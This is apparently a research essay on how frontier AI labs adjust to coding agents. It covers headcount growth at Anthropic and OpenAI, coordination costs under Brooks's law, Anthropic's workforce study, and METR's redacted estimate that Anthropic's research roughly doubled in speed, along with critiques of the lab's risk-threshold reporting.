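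Pressure from investors and rivals may have shortened the restrictions. UNN interprets this pressure as the reason Anthropic chose 14 days instead of the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends, though Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait. Investors don't always object to caution, however. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, though one rise is weak evidence.

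Pressure to produce more seems to have a greater effect on human checking. The company with the doubling target kept up by letting work skip human review, and a lab in a close race could do the same. Skipping review shortens the queue but may let through faults that force the lab to stop later, as Anthropic had to when flawed practice tasks got past its checks.

Anthropic halted work on most new features in April, which is some evidence that a lab racing its competitors will accept a temporary loss of output to reorganize. LinkedIn similarly stopped work on new features for two months in 2011. But Anthropic's main reason was to protect its systems from attack, so the halt doesn't show that a lab would accept the same loss just to make better use of its coding agents.

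## Headcount growth and the cost of coordinating change

Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to about 5,300 by 30 September 2026, and OpenAI has also grown quickly. This growth weakens the argument that frontier labs adjust quickly because they are small. In a small company, fewer people have to agree to a change and fewer systems can break because of it.

### How large the labs are

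EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic grew from roughly 940 staff at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in the latest count. Its source is the registration statement Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* gives the same counts and dates the filing to 26 October. A week before the filing, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, put the number at more than 3,500. The filing is the better source because a company can be held liable for mistakes in it.

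The figures for OpenAI are less firm. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build Codex, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the company grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 during his year there. The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026* relays a Financial Times report from March 2026 that OpenAI had about 4,500 people and wanted about 8,000 by the end of the year. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. The table's 2023 counts come from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*.

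| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 770 |
| Mid-2024 | | Just over 1,000 |
| End of 2024 | 940 | |
| Mid-2025 | | Over 3,000 |
| March 2026 | | 4,500 |
| September 2026 | 5,300 | |
| End of 2026 | | 8,000 (reported plan) |

Google DeepMind belongs to a company with well over 100,000 employees. DeepMind's researchers can change their own team's habits themselves, but they have to ask the rest of Google before changing shared systems.

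Anthropic's technical staff is no longer a small group, because it grew along with the rest of the company. Its share of the total fell only from 61 to 56 percent over a year, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, while the whole company tripled. Technical staff therefore grew about 2.75-fold and everyone else about 3.4-fold. If the 56 percent still held in September, Anthropic had about 3,000 technical employees, three times its entire staff at the end of 2024, though not all of them train models.

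No such split is available for OpenAI. Its planned hires were to work in product development, engineering, research and sales. Jacobs, in *OpenAI plans to double its workforce as it pivots to enterprise AI*, adds that a significant share would work inside customers' organizations to help them adopt AI. Hiring those people would make OpenAI much bigger without making its research much harder to coordinate.

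Anthropic has also expanded abroad. In September 2025 it planned to triple its international workforce that year and open its first Asian office, in Tokyo, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). People in Tokyo start work at about the time their colleagues in San Francisco go home, so getting an answer from the other office can take a day.

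### Brooks's law and the number of pairs

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now called Brooks's law. New people have to learn the project from those who are busy building it, someone has to divide the work again, and more people have to keep one another informed.

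A simple count shows how fast that last cost could grow. Each of n people can pair up with n − 1 others. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

Anthropic's staff grew 5.6-fold, from 940 to 5,300 people, which raised the number of possible pairs of employees about 32-fold, from 441,330 to 14,042,350.

Coordination cost didn't grow anything like that much, because most of those pairs never need to speak. Suppose a company puts everyone in teams of ten, and only the team leaders deal with other teams:

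| | 940 people | 5,300 people | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams | 94 | 530 | 5.6-fold |
| Pairs within teams | 4,230 | 23,850 | 5.6-fold |
| Pairs of team leaders | 4,371 | 140,185 | 32-fold |
| All possible pairs | 441,330 | 14,042,350 | 32-fold |

The teams cut the number of pairs at the larger company by almost 99 percent. Work inside a team is no harder to coordinate than before, since everyone still has nine teammates. But the number of pairs of leaders has grown 32-fold, as fast as the number of pairs of people would have without teams. Most leaders can ignore one another on an ordinary day, but they have to coordinate when the company changes something they all use.

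### Changes that cross teams

A team needs ten people to agree before it lets an agent write its tests, whether the company employs 940 people or 5,300. But a new rule about who may approve changes to shared training code affects every team that uses the code. If 30 teams use it, one person with enough authority can write the rule after talking to each team's leader once, which takes 30 conversations rather than the 435 needed for every pair of leaders to meet.

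How much longer the change takes then depends on whether the teams can adapt at the same time. Suppose each team needs two weeks on average, with some finishing in days and a few taking much longer. The change is complete when the slowest team is done. If the times follow a standard random pattern (the exponential distribution), the average wait for the slowest of k teams is

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) weeks

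If teams can adjust at the same time, 5 teams take 4.6 weeks and 30 take 8, so six times as many teams take less than twice as long. If they have to go one after another, 5 teams take 10 weeks and 30 take 60. That might happen because a small security group must approve each team's setup, or because each team relies on tests that the previous one writes.

A lab that has grown sixfold may take only slightly longer to make the same change, or up to six times as long, depending mostly on how many of its systems are shared.

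### Teaching the new people

Growth also takes up experienced staff's time. Suppose a new employee works at half speed for three months and uses a fifth of a colleague's time. In a company that grows by 20 percent a year, about 4.5 percent of the staff are in their first three months, and the company loses about 3 percent of its capacity. In a company that triples every year, 24 percent are that new and the loss is about 17 percent. The loss continues as long as the company keeps growing at that pace.

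New hires often learn from the colleagues who know the systems best, and a lab needs those same people to redesign review and planning around agents. Hiring can therefore delay a reorganization even if every new employee is excellent and likes the new tools.

### A year at OpenAI

After a year at OpenAI, French-Owen had been there longer than about 70 percent of his colleagues. He wrote that growth that fast breaks nearly everything about how a company runs, including how people communicate, who reports to whom and how products get released.

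Some of the damage was in the code. OpenAI had several libraries that did the same job, and people put code in its main server program when it didn't belong anywhere else. Tests on the shared code failed more often than he expected, and some took about half an hour. Extra code from agents would pile up in these conditions. Teams also duplicated one another's work, building three or four prototypes of Codex before the company decided to launch one.

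Yet Codex went from its first lines of code to launch in seven weeks, with a team of about seventeen. When the team needed help from experienced ChatGPT engineers shortly before the launch, it asked their managers and had two of them the next day, without waiting for a quarterly plan. A company of 3,000 could still move people within a day, which many much smaller companies can't do.

OpenAI's leaders can also redirect whole teams. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly issued a "code red" that paused less important projects and moved people to the company's core products. But changing how teams work is harder than reassigning them, because they can bring their old review rules and habits with them.

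French-Owen is one former employee, and he worked on a product that the company badly wanted to release. His account is good evidence that one team could move fast despite the disorder. It provides little evidence about the people who train OpenAI's largest models, and it predates the months when agents began doing most of the coding.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence. Anthropic published it on 16 October, and two of its four authors are economists at the company. Wilmers is a professor at MIT, and Catipon is a data scientist at the software company Atlassian.

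The researchers combined employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars, interviewers' notes on job candidates and 17 long interviews with employees. 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest press account of the method in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. To estimate how coding agents affected output, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted them with 74 who had not yet. They controlled for constant differences between people and for anything that affected everyone in a given month. Output rose sharply after adoption, but some engineers may have adopted agents just as they began projects that needed a lot of code, which would exaggerate the effect.

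From December 2025 to May 2026, the number of saved code changes per engineer rose about 5.1-fold, while contracts per legal employee rose 3.1-fold, deals per salesperson 1.7-fold and hires per recruiter 1.4-fold. The researchers acknowledge that more code isn't necessarily better code, so they compared agents' code with code that the same person had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the code base. Engineers were about equally likely to delete or reverse either kind within 90 days.

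The share of junior people among Anthropic's new technical staff fell from 27 percent in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. In January 2026, some teams began to discuss needing fewer juniors, and by April engineering and research teams were giving junior hiring a lower priority. In a survey that month, roughly one in three machine learning managers and one in five software engineering managers said AI had led them to cut back on hiring. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes that technical hiring still grew in absolute terms.

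Interviewers also paid more attention to candidates' use of AI tools. They commented on it in about 5 percent of assessments for technical jobs in 2024 and about 15 percent in 2026. For other jobs, the share rose from 7 to 28 percent.

In 2026, employees with at least a year at Anthropic were 50 percent more likely to change departments in any given month than in 2025. In the spring, one design team handed over the writing of short texts for the company's website to agents, then moved to writing instructions and tests for Claude. Managers began coding more too, and according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the number of code changes they saved doubled.

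All this happened within months, in a company of several thousand people that was growing very fast. It is the best evidence so far that a large lab can reorganize quickly. But neither change required many teams to agree on a shared rule. Cutting junior hiring took nothing away from current staff, and the same was true at the large firms that adopted Copilot. The design team could change its own work.

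In August, agents under employees' direct control logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organizations, the ratio was 19 to 1. But agents in these interactive sessions spent about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to answer a question, approve something or give the next instruction. If the six hours include the waiting, agents worked for only about 1.2 of them.

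An idle agent costs much less than an idle employee, and someone who leaves a session open during lunch adds an hour of waiting without delaying anything urgent. So the 80 percent does not measure lost output. It also reflects a shortage of human attention more than a problem caused by growth, because an agent usually waits for the one person who started it, and that would happen even in a company of ten. Hiring could even reduce the shortage, but only once new employees know enough to answer the agents' questions.

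The median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff without management duties spent 16 percent more. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the rise to the company's growth.

That is a small increase for a company that tripled its headcount. If each person's meetings had grown in proportion to the number of colleagues, someone who spent ten hours a week in meetings would now spend thirty, not eleven or twelve. Anthropic must have kept most of its people from needing to coordinate with most of the others. Calendars don't show all the effects of growth, however. Coordination can move into written messages, and some decisions may not get made because the right people never meet. Agents may also have affected meeting time, because engineers who write less code by hand have more time for meetings.

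Anthropic published the study a few weeks before its shares began trading. Outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned its motives and framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). A company that sells agents benefits from evidence that agents raise output, and even the finding that people are the bottleneck makes the agents look good. The company has less to gain from reporting a rise in meetings, so there is less reason to doubt that finding.

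### People with nothing to unlearn

One clear advantage of fast growth is that new hires don't have to give up an old way of working at the company. At least 82 percent of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024, even assuming nobody left. Claude Code came out in February 2025, so most employees have never worked at Anthropic without a coding agent.

Anthropic now hires few juniors, so its new employees may bring habits of review and planning from, say, ten years at a bank or a large software company. Senior people probably need less teaching, so the change in hiring reduces the training burden Brooks described, but it also weakens the advantage of new hires having no old routines to unlearn. Hiring managers seem aware of the problem, since they now put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical specialties.

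Companies that grow by buying others have a harder time coordinating change, because whole teams arrive with their own code and routines. OpenAI agreed to buy two software companies, Astral and Promptfoo, in March 2026.

### Agents that replace some coordination

Agents can answer questions that would otherwise interrupt a colleague. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, reports from Anthropic's 2025 survey that employees often asked Claude instead of one another. This could greatly reduce the teaching needed at a company where a quarter of the staff may be new. But employees also had fewer chances to work together and learn from experienced people, so they may not learn some things they will need later.

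Agents also let people work without help from other departments. One Anthropic salesperson built a dashboard and a system for tracking sales in three to four hours. Before agents, the salesperson would have had to ask an engineering team and wait. Anthropic now has one more piece of software that may need repairs, but the two departments usually don't have to coordinate.

Anthropic's own habits also make it easier to pass on some of the unwritten knowledge that slows down other organizations. Work done there in private messages and unrecorded meetings is, in the study's words, "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". When employees put decisions where Claude can read them, new employees can find them too.

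But agents also create coordination work. Nontechnical employees would need about half their working week to read everything their agents write. The share of interactive Claude sessions that staff devoted to managing agents, for example by writing standing instructions or having agents check one another, rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. (Bot Mutiny wrongly describes the 22 percent as a share of employees' time.) According to the Russian business outlet Инк, employees repeatedly said it was necessary to settle things face to face, which the company links to trust and responsibility. Although an agent can explain a proposed approval rule to thirty teams in an afternoon, it can't accept responsibility for the rule if something goes wrong.

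### Facebook's growth

Facebook is the strongest precedent for growing without slowing down. In *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA*, Savor and colleagues (2016) found that output per engineer stayed about the same while the number of engineers grew 20-fold and the amount of code 50-fold over about six years. They credit continuous deployment. Engineers who release small changes don't have to wait for everyone else's, so each new engineer adds less coordination work.

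This is hard to reconcile with a version of Brooks's law in which every new employee makes the rest less productive. But Anthropic grew faster than Facebook. Facebook's headcount grew twentyfold in six years, or about 65 percent a year, while Anthropic's went from 940 to 5,300 in 21 months, or about 170 percent a year. Under the earlier assumptions about new employees, teaching them would have taken about 8 percent of Facebook's capacity and about 15 percent of Anthropic's.

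Savor and colleagues also measured output in code, which is weak evidence of how long the company takes to change its methods. A company can be good at its usual work at any size and still be slow to change how it does that work. Facebook, for example, kept each engineer's output steady but still needed a year, from 2016 to 2017, to overhaul its releases.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's figures. In the third quarter of 2026, its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Headcount growth plainly didn't stop engineers from producing more code, but the tools improved so much over those two years that they could have hidden a large loss of output to coordination. If better agents would have raised output per engineer 60-fold in a company that stayed small, a 45-fold rise would mean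 that growth had left output a quarter lower than it would otherwise have been.

### What is left of the argument from size

Growth has considerably weakened the argument that frontier labs adjust faster because they are small. With about 3,000 technical staff, Anthropic can no longer expect to change a shared rule faster than other software companies because it has fewer people to consult. Honeycomb had 64 people using Claude Code in March 2026, so if small size shortens the adjustment lag, Honeycomb now has the advantage. OpenAI is probably in a similar position to Anthropic, and Google DeepMind could have a size advantage only for changes that didn't involve the rest of Google.

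It is less clear that growth has made the labs slower. Anthropic was larger in 2026 than in 2025, yet it changed its hiring and many of its roles within a few months of the better agents arriving, which suggests that size was not the main influence on how fast it adjusted. But those agents also gave it a much stronger reason to change than it had a year before, and a smaller Anthropic might have changed even faster.

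Small teams inside the labs can still move quickly, as the Codex team did. That helps a lab with changes that one team can make alone, but any software company can give a team of seventeen the same freedom.

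## Whether fast uptake has sped up research

In October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff think AI probably caused most of the speed-up. If they are right, at least one frontier lab has turned heavy use of AI into better models as well as more code. But the estimate is very uncertain, and the published version lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

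### What METR examined

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people's work and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data.

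*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of the information it saw. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, and the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time. METR also saw headcounts, code records, spending on agents, staff surveys, and documents about research that AI had done by itself. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

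According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. It relied on scores Anthropic gave it, so only its analysis is independent.

### Measuring the speed-up with a benchmark index

METR's main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, but an index can remain useful if harder tests are added.

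To measure research acceleration, METR compares how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

research acceleration = points gained per year after October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

METR estimates that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date as before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An increase from 10 points a year to 19 would give the same ratio. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

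The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on which models METR included and how it modeled the difficulty of the tests, and other reasonable choices give quite different answers.

| Analysis | Research acceleration |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
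| Range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment from all its evidence | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |

A value of 1.1 would mean that almost nothing had changed. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone can't rule out a very small speed-up.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

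### One jump or a faster trend

A lab can seem to speed up because it has produced one unusually good model. Suppose the lab's score normally rises by 10 points a year, and one model adds an extra 9. The lab gains 19 points that year, as it would if its rate of progress had nearly doubled. The two cases differ in the second year, when the lab gains 19 points again if its progress has sped up, but only 10 if the extra 9 were a one-time jump.

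Anthropic's public models are consistent with either a lasting change in pace or a single jump. Thezvi acknowledges that someone who looked only at those models could argue that Claude Mythos was a jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. METR also had scores for three newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training them in July, in August or September, and in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These scores make a lasting change look more likely.

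Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes its tests of that model, gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because METR included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

A better way of working would also be likely to produce a lasting change, since researchers can reuse it on the next model. But the three models cover only a few months. If all three benefited from the same few discoveries, Anthropic could still return to its old pace in 2027.

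### Why METR settled on about twice

METR based its overall judgment on the benchmark scores and on interviews and internal data that it can't publish. Most of the project team came to think that a doubling was likely.

*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, includes METR's explanation that a clear acceleration would have been surprising. Research tends to get harder as the easy improvements run out, and much of the progress in AI has come from using more computing power. A lab would probably have to increase some other input a great deal to speed up despite this.

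The judgment applies only to "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and a result that someone can check, such as fixing a program until it passes a test. It doesn't cover deciding which of twenty research ideas deserves a month of computing power, because nobody can grade that choice until much later, if ever. If Anthropic's models improved twice as fast at well-specified tasks but no faster at choosing research ideas, the index would still show a doubling.

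METR says it may also have overestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to causes other than AI, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. In the example with 10 and 19 points, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to 1.6 if a more normal early rate were 12 points a year.

It could also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and AI's real-world effects have sometimes grown faster than the index. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's models now answer most questions correctly on many of the benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure improvement in the newest models.

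### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. If a lab triples its training compute every year, the extra compute helps every year, but this steady growth can't explain why the models improved faster in the last year.

METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 10 points a year to 20, AI would account for 8 of the extra 10 points, and the rate without AI's added help would have been 12. AI would have multiplied the rate by about 1.7 (20 ÷ 12), so the overall rate can double without AI alone doubling it.

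AI's contribution is uncertain partly because the total acceleration is uncertain. An 80 percent share would be only 2.4 extra points a year if the true acceleration is 1.3 times, but 16 if it is 3 times. The 80 percent figure is also a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff don't agree on the share.

In an interview reported by Brinsa, one researcher said that coding an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, but that with AI people now try many more. Another interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. This is a serious rival explanation because Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards.

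The AI mostly served as an assistant. According to METR, it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". People still chose the direction of the work, so Anthropic's planning and review could have affected how much the company gained from the AI.

METR's findings put a rough upper limit of twenty months on how long Anthropic took to benefit substantially from its new tools. Claude Code came out in February 2025, and by October 2026 AI was probably making a large difference to the company's research. Full adjustment may take longer, but nobody has measured how much more Anthropic could get from the same tools.

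METR also found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that seemed likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detail.

### Polls in which staff reported a twelvefold gain

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much more productive AI made them. In October, the average answer for the most capable internal model was about 12 times. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

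METR considers the polls very weak evidence of research acceleration. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and Infobae notes METR's point that speeding up individuals isn't the same as speeding up the whole company. The difference between 12 and 2 could come from slow reorganization or from other limits.

A few enthusiasts can also greatly raise an average. If nine people say that AI has doubled their productivity and a tenth reports a 100-fold increase, the average reported multiple is 11.8, even though the typical respondent reported only a doubling.

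An earlier, lower figure had already drawn doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls for a closer look at how much employees gain, preferably by asking those who have thought hard about the question rather than a representative sample. It also suggests correcting for low-value tasks that people do only because AI makes them easy. Its author would expect powerful AI substantially sooner if the gain turned out to be much larger than he thinks.

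In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day as before, but the company is similarly cautious, calling that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

METR regards the interviews and surveys as consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. But such imprecise answers would also be consistent with a range of other figures, so they add little support to the estimate of about a twofold speedup.

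### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose the removals. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

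Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would give other labs "a roadmap" for going faster.

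That is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method. It is harder to judge as an argument for hiding evidence about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, because outsiders can't tell how closely that evidence is connected to the method. The redactions also remove the details most useful for understanding adjustment lags, such as which parts of the research got faster and what slowed down the rest.

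Thezvi infers that the benchmark index is only the part of the case that METR could publish, and that the unpublished part is stronger. He suggests that Congress should ask to see the full report. METR describes the unpublished evidence more cautiously, saying that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment far more than METR considers ideal.

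METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work. METR admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities.

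These problems could bias METR in Anthropic's favor, but it isn't obvious which finding would help Anthropic. Anthropic is about to sell shares, and a large acceleration may impress investors. But it also invites regulation, and is awkward for a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down.

### How the estimates changed during 2026

Six months earlier, in May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and found the public evidence on this subject inadequate. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so. Most of its automatic tests had become too easy to settle the matter, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

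The survey's most important question asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Respondents who put the chance at 45 percent had to give the same answer as those who put it at 1 percent, although a safety team would treat those estimates very differently.

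METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes further faults:

- The title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. One table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".
- Five of the 16 people at first gave some other answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers implied low risk.
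- After these conversations, four of the five agreed that the chance was below 50 percent. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants thought the model had reached the threshold.

METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because its own randomized trials had shown that such questions are hard to answer reliably. It still agreed, based on other evidence, that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. That evidence included its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research in months of public use.

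A broader criticism in the May review has held up well. METR objected that Anthropic was looking only for full automation, when AI could speed up research dramatically before then. For example, AI might do all the coding, run all the experiments and analyze the results while people still chose the direction. METR recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs, and it examined both, among other data, in the autumn.

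In its public Risk Report for August, Anthropic directly estimated that AI had accelerated its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

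The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, so a public statement that the factor was below 2 suggested more precision than Anthropic had. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Thezvi recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration of at least 1.5 in September. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's report then gave 1.9. Part of that increase came from adding newer models to the data, so the figures don't show that research sped up by that much in a few weeks.

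The estimates matter for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing after she read the November assessment and Anthropic's policy that the threshold seemed to have been crossed.

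McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood relative to its policy.

Forecasters disagreed about how surprising the result was. If METR is right, Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of a 1.15 to 1.3 times speed-up this year was clearly too low. Thezvi had expected something like METR's result and thinks a simple extrapolation leads to AI that improves itself without people in less than a year. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads and got near-full automation by the end of 2027. Such extrapolations assume that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones, and METR's uncertainty about bottlenecks is a good reason to doubt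 that.

### OpenAI's evidence and growth in revenue

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. The figures relevant to adjustment in OpenAI's posts on research acceleration mostly measure use, such as how long agents run, how much researchers spend on them and how often people have to step in. Researchers could use agents ten times as much and still improve the models no faster than before, if most of the extra experiments produced nothing useful. The Indian Express also quotes OpenAI as "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028, but that is a target and doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's models improve today.

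Revenue is easier to compare across labs, but it is a poor guide to research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold.

Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, which could explain the apparent acceleration. For example, if one company earns $90 million and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

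### More code and more releases at other firms

The best comparison from ordinary software development is Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. If both figures applied to the same programmers, they would be doing more than twice as much coding for each release as before (2.8 divided by 1.3).

The pattern is similar at Anthropic, where the amount of code has risen much more than the rate at which its models improve. In both cases, most of the extra activity doesn't show up in the final output. But the 30 percent and METR's doubling measure such different things that comparing them can't show whether a lab has adjusted faster than other firms.

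A company can put more or less into each release, so the number of releases may not show how much its product has improved. The payroll company's releases might triple if it started sending out every correction separately, even though customers would get the same improvements as before. Its releases might fall if it used agents to build a much better product and sent that out once a year. METR's index measures how well each model performs, so splitting the same improvement across three models wouldn't raise the rate of improvement.

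The two measures also apply at different stages. A software company's release has been through review, testing and approval, and is available to customers. METR counted models from the time when most of Anthropic's employees could use them, including three that Anthropic had not released. A lab could double its internal progress while security checks kept its release schedule the same.

For a research lab, the internal date is the right one to use, because a better model can help with the next round of research before any customer sees it. The payroll company gets little from a better payslip program until its customers have it. A fair test would compare both companies at the same stage, for example by measuring how much the payroll company's internal test version improved each month.

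## Telling slow adjustment apart from other limits

In October 2026, Anthropic's staff thought AI made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The gap could mean that Anthropic still has a lot of reorganizing to do, but it could have other causes. Suppose a researcher says an agent has cut the coding for an experiment from twelve hours to one, yet her team finishes only twice as many experiments as it used to. There are at least four possible explanations:

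- Reorganization is unfinished. Her code waits two days for a reviewer because the approval rules date from when people wrote everything by hand.
- The tool isn't good enough yet. The agent writes the code but can't judge which experiment is worth running, so she still spends days on that.
- Something fixed sets the pace. The experiment needs a week of computing time, however quickly she writes the code.
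- She overestimates the gain. The coding would have taken four hours by hand, not twelve.

A researcher at a frontier lab might estimate that AI tools have greatly sped up her work, yet finish her projects only slightly sooner because she still has to wait for review, choose experiments, and wait for computing power to run them. Only the wait for review is an adjustment lag, because the lab could remove it with the tools it already has. The lab would need a better model to help her choose experiments, and more computing power to run them sooner. If she has overestimated how much the tools help, the gap to explain is smaller.

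### How a twelvefold gain can become a twofold one

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect if the other parts take as long as before. If a share p of the work goes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

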